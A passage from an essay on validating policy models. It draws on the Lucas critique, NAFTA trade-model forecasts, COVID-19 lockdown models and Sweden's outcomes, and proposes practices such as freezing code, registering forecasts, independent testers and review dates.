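In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why a model with an excellent forecasting record can still be wrong about the effects of a new policy. The econometric models of the time estimated people's behaviour from past data. But people act partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the behaviour that the models were fitted to.

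Suppose that firms hire more workers when prices rise faster than they expected, because they mistake the rise for extra demand for their own products. In percentages, the true relationship is:

*unemployment = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)*

For decades inflation stays around 2 per cent, with small random changes, so everyone expects 2 per cent. An economist who looks only at inflation and unemployment will find that the data fit another equation perfectly:

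*unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × inflation*

This seems to show that the government can cut unemployment to 3 per cent by letting inflation rise to 6 per cent, but that may work for only a year. Once people expect 6 per cent inflation, it no longer surprises them, and unemployment returns to 5 per cent while inflation stays at 6.

Only data from a period in which policy changed could have exposed the mistake, because the second equation fits every year of the old policy, including the years the economist held out for testing.

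Lucas wanted economists to build models from things that policy does not change, such as people's tastes and the available technology, and derive behaviour from them. This is sensible, but a modeller can be wrong about what stays fixed. The trade models discussed below contain that mistake.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it makes it false, and self-fulfilling if publishing it makes it true, as when a rumour that a bank will fail leads its customers to withdraw their money. eoinaldo's comparison of this problem with the Lucas critique is loose, because the two have different causes. A self-defeating forecast fails because people respond to its publication, but in Lucas's case they respond to the change in policy, so the forecast would fail even if it were never published.

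It is sometimes possible to publish a forecast that remains correct after people react to it. Suppose that 500,000 people will die if nobody is warned, and that each death in the published forecast makes people careful enough to prevent 0.8 deaths:

*actual deaths = 500,000 − 0.8 × published forecast*

In this example, publishing a forecast of 500,000 deaths leads to 100,000 deaths, so the forecast looks absurd, while publishing a forecast of 278,000 leads to 278,000 deaths. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed that a forecast that stays accurate after it is published exists under fairly general conditions. To find it, the forecaster still has to know how people will react, which is usually the hardest part. Publishing the accurate forecast is also worse here, because 178,000 more people die than if the wrong one is published.

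A forecast may turn out wrong because people heeded its warning. Any forecaster whose warning does not come true can claim this, so the claim needs separate evidence that people changed their behaviour after the warning.

### What the trade models predicted about NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994 and, together with an earlier agreement between the United States and Canada, cut average tariffs between those two countries and Mexico from almost 9 per cent in 1989 to near zero. Policymakers had relied mainly on general-equilibrium models for advice about its effects. Kehoe (2003), in *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models*, compared the predictions of three of the most prominent models with what happened and found that they had "drastically underestimated" the effect on trade. They also missed much of the difference between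 industries.

Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl (2013), in *Using the New Products Margin to Predict the Industry-Level Impact of Trade*, repeated the test with trade data for 1989 and 2009. For each industry, they calculated how much exports had grown relative to the exporting country's national income. They then correlated this growth with the models' predictions, giving more weight to industries that traded more in 1989. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models had predicted exactly which industries' exports grew most, and 0 would mean that the predictions did not help tell the industries apart.

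For one leading model, Brown-Deardorff-Stern, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in Canadian exports to the United States was −0.28. The industries it predicted would grow most tended to grow less than others. A model by Horacio Sobarzo had a correlation of −0.12 for Mexico's imports from Canada and the United States. It predicted that chemical imports would fall by 2.7 per cent relative to Mexican income, but they rose by 218.5 per cent. In *The Challenges of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reforms*, Kehoe writes that the forecasts presented at a 1992 conference, including one he helped to make, had correlations with events that "average about zero".

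Shikher's *Predicting the Effects of NAFTA* gives the size of the errors in each country's predicted total exports. The last column comes from his own later model.

| Change in exports relative to national income, 1989–2008 | Actual | Brown-Deardorff-Stern forecast | Shikher's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | +66.7% | +4.3% | +45.4% |
| Mexico | +120.3% | +50.8% | +130.4% |
| United States | +39.2% | +2.9% | +24.0% |

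The gap between the first two columns overstates the forecasters' error. They estimated the effect of NAFTA with everything else unchanged, while the first column reflects everything that affected trade over nineteen years, including a collapse of the Mexican peso. A general rise in trade is a weaker excuse for the poor correlations, because it would lift every industry without changing their ranking.

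The forecasts did better on other questions. *Predicting the effects of NAFTA with the BDS, GTAP, and EK models* (Fox, Shikher and Tsigas, 2015) reports that later studies generally found that NAFTA had little effect on employment, prices and welfare, as the models had predicted. According to an article in *The Economist* quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Can macromodels and simulations be trusted?* (2006), Kehoe's only comfort is that the economists did better than Ross Perot, the presidential candidate who had warned of huge job losses.

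### Why they missed the new trade

In the models, buyers see each country's version of a product as different, and their preference for each version is set by how much of it they already bought. In the simplest case, removing a 9 per cent tariff multiplies an existing flow of trade by 1.09 raised to the power of the elasticity, a measure of how easily buyers switch between countries. An elasticity of 3, about what the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model used, multiplies trade by 1.3, while Shikher's 8.28 multiplies it by about 2.

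Neither number can make a very small trade flow grow into a large one. Cars made up less than 1 per cent of Mexico's exports to Canada before the agreement and more than 15 per cent by 1999, according to the article that Marginal Revolution quotes. The models had attributed the small amount of trade to buyers' tastes and assumed that a trade agreement would not change them. Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach (2016), in *Quantitative Trade Models*, point out that this rules out any effect of a new trade policy on how strongly buyers favour home products. The Lucas critique therefore applies to these models too, although they were built on tastes and technology.

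Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl tried a much simpler rule. They sorted 1,836 products by how much two countries traded them and marked the least-traded ones that together made up 10 per cent of trade. They then predicted that the industries with the largest share of such products would grow most. Among Canada's exports to Mexico, 1,326 products fell into this group, while the six most traded made up another 10 per cent. The rule's correlation with actual growth averaged only 0.39 across the six trading relationships, but in each it was positive and higher than the Brown-Deardorff-Stern model's. The rule has no theory behind it, which Kehoe calls its major downside. The researchers also found the pattern in data that included the NAFTA countries, so the test was not entirely out-of-sample.

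Shikher's model, which lets firms within an industry differ in productivity, did much better still. Its predictions for each industry's share of imports had a correlation of 0.95 with the outcome, against 0.31 for the older model. But he built it after NAFTA took effect, and its figures for trade barriers other than tariffs, such as quotas and regulations, date from 1999–2001 because no earlier ones were available. Shikher attributes most of the older model's poorer correlation to its treatment of these barriers. Fox and colleagues reply that the later figures should make the forecast of growth too low, since NAFTA had already reduced some of the barriers, and that the pattern of barriers across industries probably changed less. That is plausible, but a forecaster in 1992 could not have used those figures.

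Even the record of what happened can be uncertain. Shikher's earlier paper puts the growth of trade within NAFTA, relative to the three countries' income, at 66.5 per cent, while his later paper puts it at 77.5 per cent for the same years. His model predicted 62.2 per cent, so its error was 4.3 or 15.3 percentage points, depending on which figure is right.

Economists still disagree about whether current models are better. Fox and colleagues fed data from before NAFTA into the GTAP model, which many governments and international bodies use, and its predictions were much closer to what happened than the original forecasts. Kehoe, Pujolàs and Rossbach tested the same model on several later trade agreements and found that it did poorly at predicting changes in individual industries.

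### Report 9 against the recorded deaths

Nobody can check Report 9's projection of 510,000 deaths without government action, because every government acted. Testers can compare its projections for strict policies with the death count, but only roughly, because the report did not model the actual British lockdown. The nearest scenarios combined isolation of cases, household quarantine, school closures and general social distancing. On 25 March 2020, two days after the lockdown began, Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that deaths would probably stay below 20,000. By early June the official count had passed 40,000.

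In *Effect of school closures on mortality from coronavirus disease 2019*, Rice, Wynne and colleagues (2020) reran CovidSim to look for the cause. They simulated the four measures starting in late March and lasting three months, and tried several values of the reproduction number, R. Values between 3.0 and 3.5 matched the recorded deaths best. The Imperial team had used lower values, 2.4 and a range around it.

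A higher R has little effect on the do-nothing total. In the textbook formula, the share of people who catch the disease rises only from 88 per cent at an R of 2.4 to 97 per cent at 3.5. R matters far more for a lockdown, as a rough calculation shows. A survey by the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine found that people in Britain had about 2.8 contacts a day just after the lockdown began, compared with 10.8 in an earlier survey. The table assumes, as in the earlier example, that R falls in proportion to contacts.

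| R before the lockdown | Growth of infections in the week before | R during the lockdown | New infections per day after four weeks, as a share of the level at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 2.6 times | 0.62 | 13% |
| 3.0 | 3.3 times | 0.78 | 34% |
| 3.5 | 3.9 times | 0.91 | 66% |

With the higher R, infections climb faster before the lockdown and fall much more slowly during it. Both effects add deaths, so a modeller who used an R of 2.4 would predict far too few.

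This makes a wrong input a good explanation for the low forecast, but it does not show that the model was right. Rice and colleagues set the starting level so that the simulation had about 15,600 deaths by 9 April, then chose R to match the deaths. These two adjustments partly guarantee a good fit. They acknowledge that changing other parameters could fit the data as well, yet conclude that the model "can accurately track" British death rates. Their best fit also implied that about 10 per cent of people had caught the virus in the first wave, a number they had not tuned, while random antibody tests suggested about 5 per cent. The tests may have missed some infections, so the error could be in the data, the model or both.

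### Would closing schools have cost lives?

The most surprising result was that adding school closures to case isolation, household quarantine and distancing for people over 70 increased total deaths in the simulation. Closures made the first wave smaller, which left more people susceptible. When the measures ended, a second wave spread among the young, then reached the old once their protection ended too. Without a vaccine, none of the milder packages kept total deaths below 200,000.

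Rice and colleagues write that school and university closures would cost lives, but they note that the input file for this scenario left university closures out. The result assumes that restrictions last about three months and that no vaccine arrives. Britain kept restrictions for longer and began vaccinating in December 2020, so for many people postponing infection ended up preventing it, and the record cannot confirm the result. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre worried that readers would take the statement about universities out of context and apply it to that autumn's campus outbreaks.

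*Estimating the impact of school closures on the COVID-19 dynamics* used observed data from 2020 to 2022 and the real dates of closures in 74 countries, then simulated the same epidemics with schools open. It estimated that closures lowered peak pressure on hospitals in 72 of the countries, and that their effect on deaths ranged from a 73 per cent reduction in Thailand to a 7 per cent increase in the United Kingdom. The British estimate is in the same direction as Rice and colleagues' result but is close to zero. Because it depends on a simulation of the epidemic with schools open, it shows agreement between two models rather than between a model and events.

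### Sweden and voluntary caution

Sweden came closest to testing what happens without a lockdown. It banned large gatherings, moved older students to remote teaching and asked people to keep their distance, but left most shops, restaurants and schools for younger children open. In April 2020 a team led from Uppsala University used a model similar to Imperial's to project about 96,000 deaths under the Swedish policy (range 52,000 to 183,000) and demand for intensive care at more than forty times the country's normal capacity.

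By early July Sweden had recorded about 5,500 deaths, and by the end of the year about 10,000. Critics often blame Imperial for the projection of 96,000 deaths, but the Uppsala team made it. Members of that team later compared a revised model with the Swedish data for April. The versions in which many people isolated themselves voluntarily came closest to the recorded deaths. Voluntary isolation is a plausible explanation, but the researchers inferred it from the deaths, so the better match is a result of calibration.

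In the first wave, Sweden's death rate per person was about five times Denmark's and roughly ten times Norway's. Both of those countries had locked down early, so Sweden's experience does not show that lockdowns were useless either.

Estimates of lives saved are too high if the do-nothing case leaves out voluntary caution. The table applies the textbook formula to a population of 65 million, with a death rate of 0.9 per cent among the infected. It assumes that people voluntarily cut their contacts by the stated amount throughout the epidemic. The last column assumes that a lockdown holds deaths at 50,000 until a vaccine arrives.

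| Voluntary cut in contacts | R | Deaths without a lockdown | Lives the lockdown appears to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 515,000 | 465,000 |
| 30% | 1.68 | 400,000 | 350,000 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 185,000 | 135,000 |

In all three rows 50,000 people die, so the death count cannot show which row is right.

The modellers reply that they never presented the do-nothing case as a forecast. It also ignored the extra deaths that overwhelmed hospitals would cause, which made its estimate too low. Caution may also fade when deaths fall, so a constant 50 per cent cut is too optimistic. These are good answers about the 510,000, but they do not fully cover the comparison between policies, on which Report 9 based its advice. Omitting voluntary caution favoured suppression in that comparison, because caution changes little when people have already given up most contacts but could make a mild policy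 much less deadly.

### How many lives did lockdowns save?

In June 2020 Seth Flaxman and colleagues, many of them at Imperial, estimated in *Nature* that measures in eleven European countries had prevented about 3.1 million deaths by 4 May. They worked backwards from recorded deaths to infections, and from infections to R. Their model let R change only on the dates when governments introduced a measure, and it attributed a reduction in R of about 81 per cent to lockdowns. To estimate the deaths without any measures, they kept R at its starting value.

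A model with this rule must attribute any fall in transmission to some measure, even if people became careful a week before the measure began. The team said its no-intervention case was only illustrative, and that in reality R would have fallen somewhat without government action. Much of the press coverage left out this qualification.

In a reply in the same journal in December 2020, the Swedish engineer Kristian Soltesz and colleagues argued that the data could not show which measures had worked, because most countries had introduced several within a couple of weeks. Sweden had no lockdown, but R fell there too. The model attributed this to an exceptionally large effect of Sweden's ban on public events, although it estimated that such bans had little effect elsewhere. It could do so because it allowed the last measure in each country to have a special local effect. Flaxman and colleagues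 had themselves written that the effects of measures introduced in quick succession were difficult to separate. This difficulty casts more doubt on the 81 per cent estimate for lockdowns than on the claim that all the changes together greatly reduced transmission.

In 2021 Vincent Chin, John Ioannidis and two others who had scored the New York death forecasts compared Flaxman's model with a second Imperial model, in which R depends on people's movement, as measured by mobile phones. They applied both to fourteen European countries. In the second model lockdowns had little or no benefit, because R was usually already low when they began. In a third model, which combined movement with government measures, lockdowns had no consistent effect. The data supported the second model best.

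This is strong evidence that the estimated effect depends on the choice of model, but weak evidence that lockdowns did nothing. A lockdown works largely by reducing movement, so a model that already accounts for movement will attribute little effect to the lockdown, even if the lockdown caused people to move less. To estimate a lockdown's effect, a model also has to estimate how much of the fall in movement the lockdown caused, and these models did not.

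### Twenty-three thousand deaths

The best-known number from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry is subject to the same dispute. The inquiry's November 2025 report concluded that if the lockdown had begun on 16 March 2020 instead of 23 March, about 23,000 fewer people would have died in England in the first wave, up to 1 July.

The number matches an estimate that Edward Knock and colleagues at Imperial published in 2021. They fitted a detailed epidemic model to deaths, hospital admissions and test results in the English regions, then simulated a lockdown one week earlier. In the model, first-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 (range 15,900 to 38,400). So even if the model is right, the earlier lockdown could have prevented anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 deaths.

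The estimated reduction of 47 per cent is roughly the right size if infections were still doubling every week, since starting a week sooner would then have halved the numbers that followed. The growth rates in the table for Report 9 imply a larger reduction, because at an R of 2.4 or more a week's delay would multiply infections at least 2.6 times. The smaller estimate is consistent with people already reducing their contacts after 16 March, when the prime minister asked them to avoid unnecessary ones.

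In 2021 the statisticians Simon Wood and Ernst Wit rebuilt the Knock model and found that it let transmission change direction only at twelve selected dates, mostly those of government announcements. They replaced this with a smooth curve that could bend at any time, and corrected two time delays to match the studies that Knock's team had cited. In their version, infections were probably already falling some days before the lockdown. They concluded that the model gave no sound basis for calculating how many people would have died if the lockdown had started on a different date. An earlier start could still have saved lives, since infections grew rapidly in the first half of March and any earlier reduction in contacts would have mattered. But it is unclear how much of the benefit required a legal order.

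The estimate also covers only the period up to 1 July. People who escaped infection in the spring could still catch the virus in the winter, and the Inquiry did not claim that 23,000 fewer people would have died over the whole pandemic. It thought that a lockdown might have been shorter, or perhaps unnecessary, if the government had introduced milder measures sooner, but the death count cannot show whether either is true.

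### Rerunning the model with what happened

Some tests of policy models work, such as rerunning the model with the conditions that actually occurred. Kehoe and his colleagues did this with a model of Spain, which in 1986 joined the European Community and replaced several sales taxes with a value-added tax. That year, oil prices also fell sharply and drought damaged the harvest. *The Challenge of Predicting the Impact of Trade Reform* (Kehoe 2014) compares the actual price changes with three runs of the model: one with the new policy alone, one with the oil and harvest shocks alone, and one with both.

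| Change in consumer prices, 1985–86 | Actual | Policy only | Shocks only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.8% | −2.3% | +4.0% | +1.7% |
| Transport | −4.0% | +2.6% | −8.8% | −6.2% |
| Correlation with the data, nine groups of goods | | −0.08 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The original forecast looked useless, but with the shocks added, the model's prices had a correlation of 0.94 with the data. The shocks alone reach 0.87, so the price data mainly test how the model responds to oil and weather, not whether it has the policy right. Government revenue is a better test of the tax reform, because simulating the policy alone gives a correlation of 0.99 with the revenue data, while simulating the shocks alone gives −0.70. A tester should therefore look for an outcome that the policy affects strongly and outside events barely affect.

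Projections for several scenarios allow a similar test without rerunning the models. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub asked several teams to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths months ahead under the same sets of assumptions, for example high or low vaccine uptake combined with a more or less infectious variant. In 2023, Emily Howerton and colleagues evaluated nearly 1.8 million of these projections. They compared each scenario's assumptions with what happened and judged the models on the periods when the two were close. Scenarios stayed close to reality for 22 weeks on average, until an unexpected variant arrived. In those periods, the teams' combined projection was more reliable than any single model, and its intervals contained about the intended share of outcomes.

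Judging a projection only when its assumptions held is fair to modellers, because they are not penalised for failing to foresee a variant. But it checks only one scenario at a time. Suppose a team projects 10,000 hospital admissions with low vaccine uptake and 8,000 with high uptake. If uptake is low and there are 10,000 admissions, the first projection passes, but the claim that high uptake would have prevented 2,000 of them remains untested.

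### Natural experiments

To test the predicted effect of a policy, researchers need two places or groups that are alike except for that policy. The economists Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used phone records of visits to American businesses in 2020 to compare nearby places across a boundary where the rules differed. Visits fell by 60 percentage points, but legal restrictions accounted for only 7 of those points. This supports the critics of the do-nothing case, although people on the side without restrictions may have taken the nearby order as a warning. Visits to businesses are also only some of the contacts that spread a virus.

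Benjamin Born and two other economists compared Sweden with a mix of other European countries, weighted so that its early epidemic matched Sweden's. Unlike Sweden, the countries in the mix locked down, and over the first half of 2020 the mix had about 75 per cent fewer infections and 38 per cent fewer deaths. An early version of the study, from that spring, found hardly any difference because the effect took three to four weeks to appear. Sweden may also differ from the mix in ways the early epidemic does not show. For example, many families in Stockholm came back from skiing holidays in the Alps just as the virus was spreading there.

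A modeller can use such a comparison as a test by running the model for both places, each with its own policy, and checking the predicted gap against the observed one. An epidemic model that predicts a tenfold gap in deaths between Sweden and the mix of countries that locked down would fail, even if it matched the death count in those countries.

### Predictions on which rival models differ

Models that agree about the past can also be told apart by a policy on which they disagree. Kehoe, Rossbach and Ruhl prepared such a test with the trade agreement between the United States and South Korea, which took effect in 2012. For Korean exports to the United States their rule was:

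*growth of an industry's exports relative to national income, in per cent = −3.6 + 160 × share of least-traded products*

For glass, where every product was among the least traded, this gives growth of about 156 per cent. For beverages, where none was, it gives a fall of 3.6 per cent. Two other teams had made predictions with general-equilibrium models, and the correlation between their predictions and those of Kehoe and colleagues ranged from 0.70 for Korea's total exports down to −0.35 for total American imports. Where the correlation is negative, at most one of the two forecasts can be close to right, so trade statistics can help tell them apart, which was not possible for models that all gave the same prediction. The 160 comes from growth after NAFTA, so the Korean test also checks whether a relationship found under one agreement holds under another, which Lucas doubted.

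The two Imperial models of lockdowns can also be tested where their predictions differ. Suppose a government orders a lockdown after people have already cut their movements sharply, and they hardly cut them further. Flaxman's model predicts another large fall in R, while the model based on movement predicts almost none. Later waves brought many lockdowns under different conditions, so a tester could fix both models, look for such cases among those lockdowns, and compare the predictions with what happened.

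## Making a model testable before it is used

Anyone who tests a model years after its publication has to work with whatever its makers kept. This is why Friedman and colleagues could score only seven of the 386 epidemic models they screened. A ministry or foundation that pays for a model can prevent this problem by requiring a few preparations as a condition of funding. It should set these requirements at the start, when the modellers want the contract and nobody has a result to defend.

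### Stating the use and freezing the model

A ministry begins by writing down the decision the model is for, the quantity needed for that decision, the place and date it applies to, and how accurate the figure must be. For example, a ministry that plans schools may need to know the number of six-year-olds ten years ahead to within 5 per cent. *Optimal Design of Validation Experiments for the Prediction of Quantities of Interest* (2023) says more generally that testers should judge a computational model by the quantities people want to predict with it.

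Stating a model's purpose takes a meeting or two. The easiest way to evade this step is to choose a purpose so vague that no result could fail it, such as "to support strategic discussion". Officials can also write down a precise purpose and later forget it. *Decision Oriented Technique (DOTechnique)* (2025) warns that people may use a model where it no longer works if nobody has documented its limits, so the statement should also list uses that the ministry rules out. *Five ways to ensure that models serve society* (Saltelli, Bammer and colleagues, 2020) calls for modellers to validate a model again for every new application. Some officials instead treat a model's long use as proof that it is valid. The Dupuy Institute's *Validation by Use* (2019) reports this defence of American military models, at least one of which has a core dating from 1969.

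Next, the team freezes the model by putting the code, input files, software versions, random-number seeds and complete output of every published run into a public archive that records the date of deposit. Zenodo, run by the physics laboratory CERN, is one such archive and is free. The output should include the intermediate variables, because early tests will need them. The work can be done in a few days if the team's files are well organized, but it may take weeks if they aren't, as it did for the CovidSim team.

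Many teams would rather promise to send their files on request. In 2011 the journal *Science* began requiring authors to send code and data to readers who asked for them. Victoria Stodden and two colleagues later tested the rule on 204 papers. They obtained code or data for 44 per cent of the papers and estimated that they could reproduce the findings of 26 per cent. In *The Case for Repeatable Analysis with Energy Economy Optimization Models* (2020, first released in 2012), DeCarolis, Hunter and Sreepathi reviewed twelve energy models and found that outsiders could not replicate the results of most of them. The closed models included PRIMES, which had supplied key results for the European Commission's energy plan for 2050. A funder should therefore withhold the last payment until an outsider has rerun the archived model and obtained the published figures.

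If a model contains military or commercial secrets, its owners can publish a cryptographic hash of the model file, a short string of characters that a standard program calculates from it. Changing anything in the file changes the string, so on the review date anyone who receives the file can check that it is the original. But a team could publish hashes for twenty versions and reveal only the one whose forecasts came true. To prevent this, the funder has to number the files and make the team reveal all of them.

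### Registering the forecasts

The team then registers its claims on a public site. To be refutable, each claim needs a date, a range, the conditions under which it applies, and the result that would show it to be wrong. Writing ten such claims may take two weeks, because the modellers have to agree on what they believe.

The best evidence that committing to a test in advance is worthwhile comes from medicine. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials funded by the US heart institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance. Registration may not explain the whole drop, but it stopped researchers from choosing the outcome that looked best after seeing the results.

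Registration only works if somebody checks the published results against the registered plan. Ben Goldacre's team at Oxford did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals, and in 58 they found discrepancies serious enough to write to the journal about. Modellers can also register very wide ranges, or so many claims that some are bound to succeed. To prevent this, a funder can limit the number of claims and score them all with a rule that penalises wide ranges, such as the interval score.

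Choosing the benchmark, the forecast a model has to beat, takes an afternoon. The testers, not the modelers, should choose it before anyone knows the outcome, because a team that wants to look good will pick one that is easy to beat, such as "no change" for a population that has grown for a century.

Holding back data has a greater drawback, because the modellers have less to learn from. With forty years of annual figures and independent yearly errors, holding back the last ten makes the estimate of a trend about 50 per cent less precise. The team can recover the lost precision by refitting the model to all forty years after the test. *Prediction--the Quintessential Policy Model Validation Test* reviewed three system dynamics models and found that predicting unseen data can reveal weaknesses that modellers might overlook when they build a model with all the data. Three cases are few, but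 the result agrees with the experience of groundwater modellers. The test's main weakness, as with Garrett's model, is that the modellers usually know roughly what happened in the held-back years.

### Testers, review dates and the power to withdraw

Paying testers is likely to be the largest expense in this procedure, because people who did not build the model need time to learn how it works. The funder should set aside money for testing when it orders the model. A team without that money should make weaker claims about its model.

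Ministries can waste money meant for testing by hiring the modellers' friends, or by giving the testers a report without the code. American energy modellers tried a better approach around 1980. Proceedings published by NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, include papers by a sponsor, an assessor and a modeller on outside assessment, and describe a project in which Texas evaluated the federal government's energy forecasting system. Texas produced much of the country's oil and gas, so it had good reason to look for faults. This comes close to the World3 team's advice to give a model to its enemies. The funder should pay the testers directly and publish their report unedited, with a reply from the modellers.

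Review dates are easy to set, but modellers evade them by replacing the model before the date arrives. The remedy is to keep scoring the old version, unchanged, alongside its replacement. British law requires the Office for Budget Responsibility, which makes the government's official economic forecasts, to assess the accuracy of its past forecasts every year. The published reviews repeatedly showed that it had expected too much productivity growth, but the forecasters took seven years to act on the error. In November 2017 they cut their forecast of that growth by an average of 0.7 percentage points a year.

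Finally, somebody needs the authority to withdraw the model. Brewer (1975), in *An Analyst's View of the Uses and Abuses of Modeling for Decisionmaking*, complained that users did not know where a model's figures came from and the experts who did know took no responsibility for them. In 2012 the British transport department had to cancel a rail contract because of errors in its modelling. A government review then counted more than 500 models that important decisions depended on, and recommended making a named senior official responsible for each.

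Making a named official responsible for withdrawing the model is an improvement, but an official who commissioned it may be reluctant to admit that it failed. It is safer to let the approval lapse on the review date unless the testers renew it, so that delay ends the model's use. Withdrawing the model is also easier if the ministry has a substitute, such as the benchmark.

### Testing a fifty-year claim within five years

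A model that makes a claim about 2076 also calculates many quantities for the years before then. Rival scenarios may differ on some of these within five years. Those quantities are early indicators, which researchers can check without waiting until 2076.

The two simplified economies used earlier to explain equifinality show how to find one. The first has resources for 250 years and the second for 1,000, but their industry grows identically until 2021. The table gives their state in 2026, with invented measurement errors.

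| Quantity in 2026 | Small stock | Large stock | Gap | Measurement error | Gap ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factories (1970 = 1) | 3.72 | 3.74 | 0.7% | 3% | 0.2 |
| Share of capital spent on obtaining resources | 8.3% | 5.0% | 3.3 points | 1 point | 3.3 |
| Share of resources left | 53% | 88% | 35 points | 25 points | 1.4 |

Industrial output can't be used to tell the small-stock economy from the larger-stock one. The share of resources left differs most between them, but it isn't known accurately enough to use. The share of capital spent on extraction differs clearly, even though industry in the small-stock economy will keep growing for another ten years.

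For a real model, the search goes like this:

1. Collect every scenario and set of inputs that fits the past acceptably.
2. Run them all for the next five years and save all the intermediate variables.
3. For each variable, divide the gap between the rivals by the measurement error and the spread within each scenario, combined.
4. Keep the variables with a ratio of about 3 or more.
5. Check across all the runs that the variable's value in year five goes with the outcome in year fifty.

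The fifth step rules out variables that differ for reasons unconnected with the claim, but it still relies on the model's own equations. *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (2014) explains that a successful comparison with observed quantities does not generally validate predictions of unobserved ones. Its method requires a model built mainly on highly reliable physical theory, which social models lack. An early indicator is therefore better at refuting a long-range claim than at confirming it. If the extraction share stayed at 5 per cent, the predicted cause of the small-stock economy's collapse in the 2030s would be absent. A rise to 8 per cent would still leave the later steps towards collapse as guesses.

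An outside event can also move an indicator, as an oil embargo would move the extraction share, so testers should register several indicators from different parts of the model and average each over two or three years. For *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), experts rated the feasibility of research questions about forecasting artificial intelligence. They rated finding out how well long-term forecasts work as the least feasible, and checking forecasts against past data and near-term progress as much more feasible.

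If no variable passes, the ministry can pay for better measurement. In the table, a survey that cut the error in remaining resources from 25 points to 10 would make that variable a good indicator. The ministry can also test the model on a place that is further along the same path, for instance by running a model of an ageing country on Japan's past. If neither works, the ministry should publish the rival scenarios together and say that no evidence available before the decision will distinguish between them.

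### How much the existing rules have achieved

Several fields already have parts of this procedure. ODD ("overview, design concepts and details") dates from 2006 and gives authors a fixed order for describing an agent-based model. TRACE is a set of headings for documenting how a team built and tested its model. One heading is for comparing the model with data that the team did not use and preferably did not know. EPIFORGE, published in 2021, is a 19-item checklist for epidemic forecasts. Its items include stating whether the authors made the forecast before the events and comparing it with a benchmark if possible.

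Good evidence that these standards have improved models is hard to find. Kristen Nixon and colleagues reviewed 136 forecasting and modelling papers on COVID-19 in the United States. A quarter of the papers did not evaluate the model's performance, half expressed no uncertainty and 36 per cent stated no limitations. These omissions show a need for EPIFORGE, but not whether it works. The closest evidence on that comes from CONSORT, a similar checklist for medical trials. A 2012 review found that reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant for only five. Checklists seem to have some effect on what authors report, but a team can fill in every item truthfully and still report that it did not test its model.

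In model comparison projects, several teams run the same scenario. DeCarolis and colleagues call this a weak form of validation. The comparison becomes a real test when organisers also check the results against measurements. In a project reported in 2013, teams ran 27 wheat models for four sites, at first without seeing all the measured yields. The models matched the yields well once the teams had enough information about the sites. The models' projections for a warmer climate still varied, and the choice of crop model added more uncertainty than the choice of climate model.

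Forecast hubs have the strongest record. They collect forecasts in a fixed format before the outcome is known, archive them publicly, and have outsiders score them against a baseline. These rules made it possible to learn that about a third of the models in the American COVID-19 hub were less accurate than a baseline that assumed no change. But a hub depends on outcomes that arrive every week, so it can score long-range models only on their early indicators.

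In sensitivity auditing, which Andrea Saltelli and colleagues proposed in 2013, the auditor varies the model's inputs and also asks who benefits from the model, which assumptions the modelers left unstated, whether they understated or overstated the uncertainty, and whether the model answers the right question. In a 2020 manifesto, Saltelli and 21 others turned this approach into five principles, on assumptions, excessive complexity, framing, consequences and ignorance.

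Their examples show what an audit can find. A British transport model needs a guess of how many people will ride in each car three decades from now. The model for a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada had 286 sub-models and thousands of parameters, but most of that detail hardly mattered because one crucial number, the time water takes to seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of a thousand. They also point out that Report 9's figure of 510,000 deaths ranged from 410,000 to 550,000 when the team varied only one parameter.

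The manifesto is persuasive about what goes wrong, but offers little evidence that principles change how modellers work. It acknowledges that modellers have not widely adopted the existing guidelines for modelling infectious diseases. Weather forecasters, the model users it praises most, improved by testing millions of forecasts.

### When no test is possible

James Hodges and James Dewar of RAND, an American policy research institute, argued in a 1992 report, *Is It You or Your Model Talking?*, that some models cannot be validated. As DeCarolis and colleagues summarise their argument, validation requires that people can observe the situation being modelled, that its structure stays the same over time, that it does not depend on things the model leaves out, and that there is ample data for predictive tests. A model of a bridge can meet all four conditions. DeCarolis and colleagues conclude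 that thirty-year energy models fail the first three, because nobody can wait thirty years, economies change their structure, and wars and inventions that the models leave out affect the outcome.

The first failure is less serious than they suggest, because testers found the errors in solar cost projections after ten years. Even *Long-term electricity market agent based model validation using genetic algorithm based optimization*, which repeats the argument that long-range energy forecasts cannot be validated, tests its model on a short recent period. The other two failures are harder to answer, because a model that passes a test in 2032 may describe an economy that no longer exists in 2057.

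In *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, Hodges (1991) listed six uses for unvalidated models: organising data, running part of an automatic system, supporting an argument from a worst or best case, suggesting ideas, illustrating an idea to a client, and training people. Each use has its own check. For a model that runs part of an automatic system, for example, it is enough that the whole system works.

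The argument from a best case is the most relevant to policy. Hodges describes JANUS, a combat simulation in which new weapons work as advertised. Real combat is harsher, so the army can reject a weapon that does badly in JANUS, but it learns almost nothing from one that does well. Meadows and colleagues used the same argument when they gave World3 free, instant technologies and the simulated society still collapsed. The argument holds only if reality is less favourable than the model. The Sussex group denied that this was true of World3, because real technology keeps improving after the first step.

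Hodges argued that when a model is used only to suggest ideas, the evidence for those ideas has to come from elsewhere. He imagined giving his fifteen-year-old nephew briefing charts with the numbers left blank. The boy fills them in, and the researchers keep any chart for which they can find a plausible explanation. Hodges wrote that the nephew is much cheaper than a combat model, and that the researchers are in the same logical position as if the model had produced the numbers.

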